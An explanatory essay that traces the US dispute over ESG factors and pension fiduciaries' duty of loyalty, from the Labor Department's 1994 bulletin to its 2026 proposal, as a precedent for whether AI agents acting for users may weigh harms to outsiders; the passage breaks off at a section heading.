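# The ESG fiduciary-duty dispute as a precedent for AI agents weighing harms to others

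## Fiduciary duty, outside harms and why the comparison with AI is made

The ESG fiduciary-duty dispute is about whether pension managers may, must or must not consider matters such as a company's pollution or its treatment of workers when they invest. ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", the usual heading for these considerations. The law requires pension managers to be loyal to the workers and retirees who will live on the money they invest. Regulators, courts and scholars in the United States have argued for more than thirty years over what that loyalty means when an investment also affects outsiders.

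An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by buying goods, booking transport or voting shares. Like a pension manager's choices, its choices can harm people it does not serve, including people not yet born. Nobody has settled whether a loyal agent may weigh that harm against its user's interests. The pension dispute may serve as a precedent because it has produced statutes, court rulings and a long scholarly argument on nearly the same question.

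### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone who makes decisions for another person and therefore owes that person legal duties of loyalty and prudence. Trustees, guardians, company directors and lawyers are fiduciaries. The person they act for is the principal or, in a pension plan or trust, the beneficiary (also called a participant in US plans). Economists call the one who acts the "agent", but "delegate" is less likely to confuse readers when some of those acting are machines.

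Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, traces these duties to a problem with delegation. The delegate needs discretion to carry out the task, and may use it to favour their own interests because the principal cannot easily observe how it is used. The obvious remedies all fall short. Principals cannot write instructions for every contingency, and removing the delegate's discretion would waste their expertise. Close supervision fails too, because people who lack the skill to do a job often lack the skill to check it. Results can also mislead, since the owner of an unsold house can seldom tell whether the estate agent was lazy or the market was slumping. Commission helps only in part. If an estate agent on 5 percent could raise the sale price by 1,000 dollars with 100 dollars' worth of extra effort, they would earn only 50 dollars more, so the commission gives them no reason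 to make that effort.

Fiduciary law instead lets the delegate act freely, but the principal may afterwards demand an account of whether the action served the principal's interests. The threat of liability is meant to keep the delegate honest. The main duties are deliberately vague, because a court uses them to work out what the two sides would have agreed had they foreseen the situation.

The duty of loyalty is the duty to act for the principal and not for oneself or anyone else. It forbids the delegate to take the principal's property and restricts conflicts of interest. The duty of prudence, which Sitkoff calls care, is the duty to decide with the care and skill of a competent person in that role. The standard is objective, so a well-meaning but careless trustee still breaches it, and a delegate with special skills is held to the standard of others with those skills. Courts can also impose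 these duties on people whose roles are outside the standard list. In *Burdett v. Miller*, a US appeals court imposed them on an investment adviser because the client had relied on claimed expertise that the client could not monitor.

In the United States, the fiduciary duties for private workplace pensions come from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights* (2026) explains that ERISA governs the people who choose and manage investments for both main kinds of private plan. Defined benefit plans promise a set pension, and defined contribution plans, such as the 401(k), give each worker an individual account. Under the statute, a fiduciary must act "solely in the interest" of the people the plan covers, and must have the "exclusive purpose" of paying their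 benefits and meeting the plan's reasonable costs. The fiduciary must also meet the standard of "a prudent man acting in a like capacity", diversify the investments, and follow the plan's documents so far as these agree with the statute.

ERISA does not govern state governments' pension funds, but many states have similar laws. The Louisiana Legislature's *Exclusive interest rule*, for instance, repeats ERISA's "solely" and "exclusive purpose" wording almost exactly.

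### Sole interest and best interest

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience*, a 2020 law review article, distinguish two versions of the duty of loyalty, a strict sole-interest rule and a less strict best-interest rule. Suppose a pension trustee buys bonds that will fund housing in a poor district, and the bonds pay as well as any comparable investment. Under a sole-interest rule, the trustee has breached the duty of loyalty if the housing was any part of the reason for buying them. The beneficiaries need to prove only the mixed motive, and the court will not ask whether the deal was fair to them. If they lost nothing, they may get no compensation, but the court can still remove the trustee.

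A best-interest rule, which is typical of company law, would let the same trustee defend the purchase by showing that the deal was fair and served the beneficiaries despite the second motive. The test is how well the principal ends up, so a second purpose is tolerable if it does the principal no harm.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff give a practical reason for having both an outright ban on conflicted deals and a fairness test. A ban suits settings where such deals rarely help the beneficiaries and the beneficiaries are poor at monitoring the fiduciary, because forbidding all of the deals is easier than sorting good ones from bad. A fairness test suits settings where people pick a fiduciary for expertise that overlaps with the fiduciary's own business. In ordinary trust law, the sole-interest rule is a default that the terms of the trust can relax, but ERISA makes it mandatory. In *Fifth Third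 Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court further restricted ERISA fiduciaries by reading "benefits" in the statute to mean financial benefits, such as retirement income.

A typical breach of fiduciary duty involves a delegate who uses the position for personal gain. The sole-interest rule also applies in the less familiar case of a trustee who gains nothing personally and wants to spare strangers some harm. Much of the ESG dispute is about whether the rule should cover such trustees.

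### Harms and benefits outside the plan

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it. The Roosevelt Institute (2021) gives the standard case of a company that pollutes without paying for it. If a chemical company saves money by dumping waste in a river, a pension plan that owns its stock benefits, while the town downstream pays to clean its water.

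An ESG factor is an environmental, social or governance consideration that someone uses in choosing investments or voting shares. A plan's manager who looks up a mining company's accident record before buying its shares is using one. The category is loose, and the investment manager Federated Hermes (2020) gave some awkward examples in a letter to the US securities regulator. Nuclear power scores well on carbon emissions and badly on the risk of a catastrophic accident, so an environmental investor could count it either way. Of two widely used indices, one had put the electric-car maker Tesla at the top of the car industry and the other had put it last. (Federated had engaged Schanzenbach and Sitkoff to study ESG investing, and their article, which draws on that work, discloses the connection.)

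A pecuniary factor is a consideration that the investor expects to affect an investment's risk or return. A manager who sells a plan's shares in an oil company because they expect lawsuits that the share price does not yet reflect is relying on one. A collateral benefit is a good effect of an investment other than its financial return to the beneficiary. A manager who sells the same shares to reduce pollution is pursuing one. The two sales may take place at the same time and price. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff distinguish them by the manager's motive, which is one reason nobody can tell from a list of a fund's holdings whether its manager has been loyal.

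Stewardship means voting shares and pressing company managers on behalf of investors. For example, a retirement plan might vote for a proposal that an oil company publish a report on climate risk. The duty of loyalty applies to how a plan votes its shares as well as to which shares it buys. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Department of Labor took this view in a 1988 letter to the cosmetics company Avon, though the department has since rewritten its guidance on the details several times.

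### The likeness to AI agents

Legal scholars already use the theory of delegation to think about AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should come back for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Pension trustees have discretion for the same reason, since nobody could specify in advance what they should buy each day for forty years.

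Principals also have trouble checking the work of AI agents, as they do with human agents, and the problem may be worse. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no human could match. A worker with a 401(k) can at least read the annual statement of a fund that trades at a human pace, while the user of an agent that makes thousands of small purchases a week is likely to check only the total.

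Delegation can also affect outsiders who have no say in it, such as the town below the chemical works in the pension case, or the people who will live with a warmer climate in 2100 when an AI agent makes a booking today. Sitkoff's account concerns losses to the principal when a delegate strays from the principal's interests. Greater loyalty would not help outsiders, because a delegate can serve the principal perfectly and still harm others. A strict enough loyalty rule might even require it. This part of the pension dispute has the most to offer on AI agents, and the situations are comparable whether or not the law treats an AI agent, or the company that makes it, as a fiduciary.

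### A freight example

For example, a firm might tell its AI agent to ship goods and give no instruction about emissions. The agent finds two freight options that would deliver the goods on the same day and in the same condition. Option B costs 300 dollars more than option A but emits 30 tonnes less carbon dioxide. At 190 dollars of harm a tonne, option B avoids 30 × 190 = 5,700 dollars of harm to others, nineteen times its extra cost. The firm would pay the whole 300 dollars, while nearly all of the benefit would go to people who have no connection with it.

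The 190-dollar figure comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). In slides for Vermont's climate council, the EPA (2024) called it the "updated central" estimate, compared with 51 dollars before. It is the dollar value of the net harm to society, including future harm, from emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. The agency's analysts projected population, income and emissions, used a climate model to estimate the resulting warming, and estimated the damages from that warming. They then discounted the damages, counting a dollar of harm for less the later it falls. The figure applies to a tonne emitted in 2020 and is in 2020 dollars. The same method gives 230 dollars for 2030, so the example's figure is slightly low for a shipment today.

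The estimated harm depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much weight harm to later people receives. The central estimate uses a near-term rate of 2 percent a year. At 2.5 percent the estimate falls to 120 dollars a tonne, and at 1.5 percent it rises to 340, nearly three times as much.

The US government no longer uses the estimate. Clark (2025), in the White House memorandum *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, with few if any exceptions, because the uncertainties were too great. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, found that officials left out any benefit of greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks when they claimed savings from ending them.

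Some people who want strong climate policy distrust the number too. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* argues that the models can produce virtually any value by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. That is a serious objection to using the figure to fine-tune a regulation, but it matters much less for the freight choice, because option B costs only 10 dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids. Even at the older value of 51 dollars a tonne, it would prevent 1,530 dollars of harm. Option A would have the lower total cost only if a tonne did less than 10 dollars of damage, worldwide and for all time.

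The arithmetic does not tell the agent whose costs it may count. Participants in the pension dispute have defended five answers:

- Only the beneficiary's financial interest counts.
- A fiduciary must also weigh long-term risks to the beneficiary, including those that start as harm to others.
- The beneficiary's own values may count alongside the beneficiary's money.
- Universal owners, investors so large and diversified that they own a slice of the whole economy, should count the harm their companies do to outsiders.
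- The legislature decides what counts, and the fiduciary follows its decision.

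## The Labor Department's changing rules, 1994 to 2026

Congress wrote ERISA's duty of loyalty in 1974 and has not changed its wording since. The Department of Labor, which enforces the statute for private plans, issued interpretations of that wording in 1994, 2008, 2015, 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, and proposed another in November 2026. Its interpretations have been stricter under Republican administrations than under Democratic ones.

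An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the committee that runs a company's 401(k) plan is choosing which of two stock funds to add to its menu. The funds charge the same fee, and the committee expects the same return and risk from both. One holds no coal companies, and some members want to choose it because burning less coal would mean cleaner air for everyone.

### Bulletins, 1994 to 2018

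In ERISA's early years those members would probably have been refused. Ian Lanoff, one of the first directors of the department's benefits office, wrote in 1980 that economic considerations were "the only ones which can be taken into account" and that fiduciaries who excluded investments for other reasons would be "acting at their peril". The Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022), the notice that set out the 2022 rule, covers this history. In the thirteen years after 1980, the department answered questions about collateral benefits one plan at a time, in letters and exemptions, many of them for the pension plans of roofers, carpenters and other building trades.

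Interpretive Bulletin 94-1, issued in 1994, addressed "economically targeted investments", which a fiduciary selects partly for their collateral benefits. A fiduciary could buy one if its expected return was at least commensurate with that of the available alternatives, and if it suited the plan's investment policy and need for diversification. When competing investments served the plan's economic interests equally well, the fiduciary could choose between them based on collateral benefits. Lawyers call this the "all things being equal" test, or the tiebreaker. If the coal-free fund tied with the alternatives, the committee could now choose it to improve air quality, and it needed no record beyond the ordinary evidence of a careful decision.

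In October 2008 the department replaced that bulletin with one that kept the tiebreaker but made it much harder to use. A fiduciary first had to conclude, from a quantitative and qualitative analysis, that the options were truly equal. The department warned that fiduciaries who relied on non-economic factors would rarely be able to defend their decisions without a written analysis made at the time. The committee could still lawfully choose the coal-free fund, but it now needed a written record showing that the options were equal. In a companion bulletin on share votes, the department told fiduciaries to weigh the cost of voting against the expected economic benefit to the plan.

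The 2015 bulletin withdrew the 2008 text and dropped any presumption that ESG investments needed extra paperwork. It also clarified that fiduciaries may treat ESG factors that affect a company's profits as part of the financial analysis itself, which matters more than the tiebreaker. If the committee expects coal companies to lose value as power stations switch fuel, it can choose the coal-free fund on that ground alone, even without a tie, and any cleaner air is legally irrelevant. A further bulletin in December 2016 similarly allowed fiduciaries to vote shares and talk to company managers where they reasonably expected this to raise the value of the plan's investment.

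In Field Assistance Bulletin 2018-01, the department left both of those texts in place but read them narrowly. It accepted that a prudent fiduciary should consider ESG issues that investment professionals would treat as material. But fiduciaries "must not too readily treat ESG factors as economically relevant", and they had to weigh each factor according to its likely effect on risk and return. A committee that intended to spend substantial plan money pressing companies about social or environmental matters might need to document how the cost compared with the expected gain.

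In 2022 the Department of Labor said that its bulletins of 1994, 2008 and 2015 differed "in tone and content to some extent" while endorsing the same test. The department had a motive to stress continuity, because it was then restoring much of the 2015 position, but the bulletins do support its account. Under all three, a fiduciary who accepted a lower expected return or more risk in order to help people outside the plan broke the law.

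### The "pecuniary factors" rule of 2020

All of these texts were guidance, which an agency can issue or withdraw without asking for public comment. In 2020 the department turned to regulation, which requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. It worried that some fiduciaries were putting unrelated objectives ahead of participants' interests. It also conceded that its varied statements over the years had contributed to confusion, and argued that a regulation would be more permanent than another bulletin.

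The Labor Department published its final rule on choosing investments on 13 November 2020, less than five months after the proposal. The rule required fiduciaries to base their choices solely on pecuniary factors, defined as those that a fiduciary prudently expects to materially affect risk or return over a suitable period. Environmental or social factors could count if they met this definition, and the final text did not mention ESG by name.

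The tiebreaker survived in a restricted form. Fiduciaries could use it only when they could not distinguish the options on pecuniary factors alone, and they then had to write down three things:

- why pecuniary factors had not been enough to decide;
- how the chosen investment compared with the alternatives on diversification, liquidity and projected return;
- how the non-pecuniary factor was consistent with participants' interest in their retirement income.

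The last item would have been difficult for the committee with the coal-free fund, because cleaner air does not obviously increase retirement income.

The rule was even stricter about default funds, where a plan puts the money of workers who don't choose their own investments. A fund could not be a default if its investment objectives or principal strategies included any non-pecuniary goal, no matter how well it performed.

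A second rule, dated 16 December 2020, covered shareholder voting. According to the Congressional Research Service, it contained two safe harbours (policies a fiduciary could adopt without fear of liability) that let plans limit their voting or not vote at all in certain situations. Fiduciaries who delegated their votes to an investment manager or voting firm had to monitor it and keep records.

The first of these rules took effect eight days before President Biden's inauguration, and the second five days before. On his first day in office, Biden ordered agencies to review the previous administration's environmental regulations. On 10 March 2021 the department announced that it would not enforce either rule while it reconsidered them. Asset managers, unions and employers had complained that officials had misread the statute and rushed the rules through without properly considering evidence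 that ESG factors could improve returns.

The department had thus backed the more permanent regulation for 57 days after it took effect. The rule remained in effect until January 2023, and ERISA lets plan participants as well as the government sue. A cautious committee therefore had to consider the rule for nearly two years after the department publicly withdrew its support.

### The 2022 rule

The replacement, published on 1 December 2022, took effect on 30 January 2023. It requires fiduciaries to rely on factors they reasonably determine are relevant to an analysis of risk and return. Those factors may include the economic effects of climate change and other ESG matters. A year earlier, the department had proposed saying that the analysis "may often require" looking at climate change. It softened the wording after commenters objected that this sounded like an order.

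The new tiebreaker applies when competing investments "equally serve the financial interests of the plan". This test is easier to meet than the 2020 version because two funds can differ in many details and still serve a plan equally well overall. The new rule also removed the special paperwork requirement and the ban on default funds with non-pecuniary goals. A fiduciary still may not accept lower returns or greater risk for a collateral benefit.

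The department also added a provision that lets a committee building a 401(k) menu consider what workers want, so long as every fund on the menu passes the financial test. The department reasoned that people who like the options may save more. The rule removed the two safe harbours and the special record-keeping requirements for share votes, but still required fiduciaries to vote in the plan's economic interest.

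Under this rule, the committee can choose the coal-free fund if it expects the fund to earn better returns, if it finds the funds financially equal and prefers cleaner air, or if it knows that workers have asked for such a fund.

### Congress and the courts

Within two months of the rule taking effect, both houses of Congress voted to rescind it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House (Almazora 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). They used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majority. The Act also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule later unless Congress authorises one, so the resolution would have constrained future administrations too. Biden vetoed it, and both majorities fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

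Meanwhile, 25 states had sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the tiebreaker let fiduciaries pursue aims other than participants' financial benefit, which ERISA forbids. In September 2023 the judge upheld the rule under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and the next month the Fifth Circuit appeals court told the judge to reconsider the case.

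In February 2025 the judge upheld the rule again. He found it consistent with ERISA because a fiduciary could consider collateral benefits only after the plan's financial interests had been fully served. This ruling is better evidence for the tiebreaker than the first, because the judge interpreted ERISA himself and gave no weight to the department's opinion. It is still the view of one trial court, and the states appealed.

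By then the department had new leadership. October Three, a benefits consultancy, quotes a status update of 28 May 2025 in the appeal, which said the department would "engage in a new rulemaking on the subject of the challenged rule". PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL’s Alternate ESG Rule* describes this as a decision to rewrite the regulation instead of defending or just repealing it. The appeal therefore served only to keep the case open while the department worked on a new rule, and a final replacement would leave the states with little to sue over. Courts have also ruled on related cases without a new rule. In January 2025 another judge in the same Texas district found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by failing to check its investment manager's ESG activism.

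House Republicans want to write a pecuniary-only test into section 404 of ERISA, which contains the duties of loyalty and prudence. The bill appears in a House committee report, and another part of it, the Retirement Proxy Protection Act, would add rules on share votes to the same section. If the bill became law, a later administration could not restore the 2022 position without Congress. The sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress unless both houses pass the bill and the president signs it before the present one ends in early January 2027.

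### The proposal of November 2026

The promised rewrite took almost eighteen months. At the end of June 2026, it reached the White House office that reviews draft regulations, according to Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026). The department announced it on 23 November and published it the next day as Federal Register document 2026-23936.

The proposal's main addition is a positive statement of the duty of loyalty. Almazora reports that fiduciaries would have to serve the plan's members alone, and could pursue only retirement income and other financial benefits for them. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, quotes the phrase "exclusive purpose of maximizing participants' interests". The proposal would remove the tiebreaker, the provision on participants' preferences, and the words "climate change and other environmental, social, or governance factors".

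The department's 2026 proposal is stricter about how a fiduciary should reason than any of its earlier texts since 1994. AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), a machine-written summary of the notice, reports that a fiduciary could not begin an investment decision with any purpose besides the plan's financial one. The fiduciary also could not consider factors collateral to participants' financial interests at any stage of the selection. The same standard would apply to default funds, share votes, written voting policies and talks with company managers.

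| | 2020 rules | 2022 rule (now in force) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that may enter | Pecuniary factors only, except in a tie | Factors relevant to risk and return, with climate and other ESG effects as examples | Only factors that bear on participants' financial interests; no mention of ESG |
| Tiebreaker | Only if pecuniary factors cannot separate the options, and with a written justification | If the options serve the plan's financial interests equally well; no special record | None |
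| Participants' preferences | No provision | May count in building a menu of financially sound funds | Provision removed |
| Share votes | The plan's economic interest; two safe harbours for not voting; special monitoring and records | The plan's economic interest; no safe harbours or special records | The new loyalty statement, which also covers engagement with companies |

The department proposed removing the tiebreaker and the preference provision because it thinks they do not fit the best reading of ERISA and that fiduciaries could use them to disguise personal preferences or other aims unrelated to the plan's benefits. The first reason follows naturally from a strict sole-interest rule, but it contradicts what the department told fiduciaries for about three decades. Even the 2020 rule, the most restrictive of the earlier texts, let a committee break a true tie. The proposal is closer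 to Lanoff's 1980 position than to any the department has taken since.

The second reason is that an outsider cannot easily tell whether a committee really found two funds equal or called them equal to justify the one it wanted. In 2020 the department responded to this suspicion by requiring a written justification, while the 2026 proposal would prevent committees from using a tie to pursue a hidden aim. An honest committee with an exact tie would also lose the tiebreaker, and would have to choose between the funds in some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin.

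The department said of the ESG wording that these issues had attracted much public controversy, and that ERISA neither favours nor disfavours any investment strategy. Removing the words does not by itself change what counts as a financial factor, since the 2020 rule did not mention ESG either. Weinberg overstates the proposal's effect in saying that it would prohibit 401(k) plans from considering ESG factors. International Business Times' *Trump Moves To Rewrite 401(k) Investment Rules. ESG Considerations Face New Restrictions* (2026) reports that it would not ban ESG funds outright, and even the proposal's critics accept this. A fiduciary who expects a flood-prone property company to lose money could still avoid its shares.

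The 2022 rule stands until a new final rule takes effect. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. The department could stop enforcing the 2022 rule in the meantime, as it did with an earlier rule in 2021, and it has already tightened its position elsewhere. In April 2026 it issued guidance on firms that advise investors how to vote, treating the use of those votes to promote public policy as a breach of loyalty (Mayer Brown, 2026). A separate proposal of 31 March 2026 would change the process for choosing the funds on a 401(k) menu. The department called that change a clarification, but Manifest's *From Prudence and Loyalty to Maximum Discretion* (2026) argues that it would decisively rewrite the language of fiduciary duty.

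### Supporters and critics

Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the new rule would stop fiduciaries from using retirement money "to advance political or social agendas". The Investment Company Institute, the trade body for US fund managers, praised it as a "straightforward approach to preserving neutrality". Fund managers have a practical interest in a settled rule, whatever its content, because their products may take years to recover their costs. Department officials also said they wanted to end the cycle of reversals.

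The department expects its proposed rule to reduce ESG investing by retirement plans, even if the rule's wording is neutral. An official told reporters that fiduciaries would "very rarely" find an ESG fund appropriate for a retirement plan. As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026) cites the department's estimate that more than 15 billion dollars of plan assets would leave ESG investments, roughly half of what ERISA plans hold in them. The estimate alone cannot show which of two explanations is right. Fiduciaries may have chosen many of these funds for collateral benefits or because workers liked them, and be unable to justify them on financial grounds. Or they may drop sound funds because they fear lawsuits. As You Sow, a charity that presses companies on environmental and social issues, believes the second explanation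 and says that the rule is meant to create fear and confusion.

The critics defend ESG investing on financial grounds. Danielle Fugere, As You Sow's president and chief counsel, agrees that ERISA requires fiduciaries to act solely in participants' financial interest. She argues that retirement plan fiduciaries have to think years ahead, and that companies which prepare for climate change or manage their workers well are safer long-term investments. In her view, ESG funds are prudent investments and the department is discouraging their use.

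As You Sow supports this with a University of Waterloo study of retirement plans at twelve technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Portfolios without fossil fuel holdings returned 8.9 percent more over ten years, which the charity says could have earned the plans' members, who number at least two million, an extra $5.1 billion. Almazora also cites Morgan Stanley, which found that sustainable funds had a median return of 4.9 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 4 percent for traditional funds.

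Neither figure proves much about the next thirty years. The first covers twelve plans over one decade and depends heavily on how oil and gas shares performed in that decade. The second covers only six months, which is too short to separate skill from luck. Even if the higher returns were reliable, they would be an argument against the official's "very rarely" but would not support the tiebreaker. If a committee expects one fund to earn more, the proposal would already let it choose that fund on financial grounds.

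Few savers are affected today. About 5 percent of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, according to the Plan Sponsor Council of America, and such funds held less than 1 percent of plan assets on average. The 2022 rule had been in effect for nearly three years by then, so permission alone was not enough to persuade many plan committees. Some may have held back because the rule might be reversed again, though low demand from workers would also explain these figures.

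### Narrow disagreements and lasting decisions

Most of the argument since 1994 has been about a narrow set of cases. If the committee had a sound financial reason for preferring the coal-free fund, it could have chosen it under any of the department's texts, and still could under the proposal. If its only reason was cleaner air, it could choose that fund only if the options were tied financially. The administrations disagreed about how close the tie had to be, how much the committee had to write down and whether workers' wishes could count. They also differed in how much they suspected fiduciaries of presenting a moral aim as a financial one. Such suspicion can change behaviour even when the legal test stays the same, because a committee may avoid a choice it expects to have to defend in court.

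In the freight choice described earlier, a firm's AI agent could avoid 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 300 dollars. The department's rules never allowed a fiduciary to spend that money for the sake of outsiders between 1994 and 2022, and the proposal would not allow it either. If the two options had cost the same, the 2022 rule would have let the agent choose the cleaner one because it was cleaner, but the proposal would not. Even the most permissive of these rules therefore lets a delegate help outsiders only when doing so costs the principal nothing.

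The courts may now matter more than the department. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and they give more respect to an agency's reading if the agency has held it consistently. The department has changed its rules too often to claim that easily. If it adopts the proposal, challengers can cite its thirty years of support for the tiebreaker and the Texas ruling of February 2025, and opponents of any later administration that restores the tiebreaker can cite the 2026 notice. A final rule in 2027 would have at most two years before the next presidential inauguration.

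Reversals do the most damage to decisions that are hard to undo. A committee can drop a share fund in a few months, but a plan that used the tiebreaker to buy a wind farm in 2023 may own it for decades. Fiduciaries have to keep reviewing what they hold, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), so under the proposal the plan would need a purely financial reason to keep the wind farm, even though it lawfully relied on a non-financial reason to buy it.

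An AI agent whose duties came from agency guidance would have the same problem. Suppose the guidance lets agents break ties in favour of lower emissions, and an agent signs a ten-year shipping contract for its user on that basis. Two years later, a new administration withdraws the guidance. The contract has eight years left, and the agent can no longer cite the tie-breaking rule to justify it. The agent's developer may also have to change how every copy decides at once, whereas pension committees adjust one at a time. An instruction from the user or a rule in a statute would probably last longer than guidance. The agent would also be safer if it recorded any financial reason for choosing the contract, since the Labor Department has accepted such reasons under every administration.

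## The view that only the beneficiary's financial interest counts

The strictest of the five answers is that a pension fiduciary may consider harm to outsiders only if it affects the money the beneficiary will receive. People who hold this view can still think pollution is a serious wrong, but they claim that someone who invests another person's retirement savings has no authority to spend any of those savings on correcting it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue for this view in detail, though they concede a good deal to ESG investors.

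### When a trustee may use ESG factors

They call ESG investing for better returns "risk-return ESG", and ESG investing to help third parties or to act ethically "collateral benefits ESG". American trust law permits ESG investing on two conditions:

- the trustee reasonably concludes that it will benefit the beneficiary directly, by improving the return for the risk taken;
- that benefit is the trustee's only motive.

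To reasonably conclude that ESG investing will benefit the beneficiary financially, a trustee needs more than evidence that well-behaved companies do better. Suppose a trustee finds that mining companies with few accidents earn steadier profits. If other investors know this too, those companies' shares already cost more, and buying them brings no extra return. In a letter to the US securities regulator, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2020) judged the evidence that investors can profit from ESG factors to be weaker than the evidence that those factors affect companies' performance. Shares in companies with high ESG scores may even be overpriced. A trustee could then lawfully buy shares in low-scoring companies, and one who would never consider this probably has some motive besides returns.

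Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also doubt that collateral benefits ESG helps outsiders much. Investors who shun an oil company hope to make it more expensive for the company to raise money. If they succeed, the company must offer investors higher returns, and the trustee's beneficiaries miss out on them. If other investors buy the shares instead, which is more likely in a large market, the company carries on as before and the beneficiaries are left with a less diversified portfolio.

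Trust law forbids collateral benefits ESG unless someone with the right to authorise it has done so. A useful test is whether the trustee could have given trust money away for the same purpose. The Sierra Club, an environmental charity, could spend its endowment on fighting pollution, so it may also sell its oil shares to fight pollution. A family trustee could not normally donate the family's money to that cause, so the trustee may not pursue it through investments either. The cleaner air the beneficiary would breathe does not justify such investments, because a trustee with that aim would probably achieve more for the money by putting solar panels on the beneficiary's house.

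The person who sets up a family trust can relax the rule in its terms, and the beneficiaries can waive it if they all consent. Suppose a mother receives the income from a trust for life, and her young daughter will inherit the capital when she dies. The mother may accept a lower return for the sake of cleaner air, but she cannot accept it on her daughter's behalf, because their interests conflict. The daughter could sue the trustee when she comes of age. For private pensions, ERISA does not allow the rule to be relaxed in the plan's terms or waived by consent.

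### Why good intentions are no defence

The demand for an exclusive motive is harder to accept, because trustees can violate it without harming their beneficiaries. In a standard teaching case, the executors of the painter Mark Rothko sold or consigned nearly 800 of his paintings to a single gallery. One executor was an officer of the gallery, and another was an artist who wanted its favour. In 1977 New York's highest court held that both had a conflict of interest, and it based the damages on how much the paintings had since risen in value. The two executors had selfish motives, but Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that the result would have been the same if their motives had been admirable.

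They apply the same reasoning to the campaign against apartheid in the 1980s. Some commentators wanted trustees to limit divestment to companies that had not signed the Sullivan Principles, a code against racial discrimination in South African operations. That would have excluded about 13 percent of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, with little effect on a portfolio's balance of risk and return. In their view, a trustee who excluded those companies out of concern for black South Africans would still have broken the duty of loyalty.

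The justification is that conflicts of interest are hard to detect. Usually only the trustee knows why they chose an investment, and a trustee who hopes to do good has an incentive to read ambiguous figures generously. The approach in the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law, is therefore "to remove altogether the occasions of temptation" rather than to try to catch trustees who have given in to it.

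Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose trustees make 100 investments partly to help outsiders. Thirty of them cost the beneficiaries 100,000 dollars each, and the beneficiaries can prove the loss in only ten. If courts judge each case on its fairness, the other twenty losses, worth 2 million dollars, go uncompensated. A flat ban that trustees obey prevents all thirty losses. It also prevents the seventy investments that don't harm beneficiaries, but the beneficiaries lose nothing if the alternatives pay equally well. Outsiders lose, but the calculation gives their loss no weight. This is a good argument for a ban as a way to protect beneficiaries, but it rests on the disputed premise that only their losses matter.

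Scholars who share that assumption still disagree about the ban. In 1980, John Langbein and Richard Posner argued that the duty of loyalty forbids social investing, but in 2005 Langbein argued against the sole-interest rule itself.

### The mineworkers' pension fund

The leading English case is *Cowan v Scargill*, decided in 1984 and reported in 1985. The pension fund for Britain's state-owned coal mines had assets of about £3 billion. The National Coal Board and the National Union of Mineworkers each appointed five of the fund's ten trustees. The union's trustees, led by Arthur Scargill, wanted the fund to stop investing overseas, gradually sell its overseas holdings, and withdraw from industries that competed with coal. They said they were thinking only of the beneficiaries. The coal board's trustees asked the court for directions.

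The judge, Robert Megarry, found that the union's trustees were carrying out union policy, whatever they said about their aims. He held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Trustees must therefore put aside their own social and political views when they invest. Megarry allowed for rare exceptions, such as a trust whose adult beneficiaries all share strict moral views.

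He also accepted that trustees may have to act dishonourably, though not illegally. He cited an earlier case in which trustees had agreed to sell a property but had not yet signed a binding contract. When a better offer arrived, they had a duty to explore it, even if they felt honour-bound to the first buyer. An AI agent held to the same duty that had promised a booking to one carrier would have to reconsider if a cheaper quote arrived before the contract was binding.

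The ruling has many critics. Trusts and Estates' *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports that some find no authority or doctrinal basis for it, and that England's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has suggested it could be disregarded. In *The Short-form 'Best Interests Duty'*, the pensions barrister David Pollard warns against the phrase "best interests", which lawyers often trace to this case. Taken literally, a duty to act in the beneficiaries' best interests has no limit, because a trustee could always do more for them, even giving them the trustee's own savings.

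Pollard would ask instead whether trustees used a power for its proper purpose. The union's trustees would probably have lost on that test too, because the power to invest a pension fund exists to pay pensions, not to promote coal sales. The test would also set a clearer limit for an AI agent, which could use the firm's money only for the task the firm set.

### "Benefits" as financial benefits

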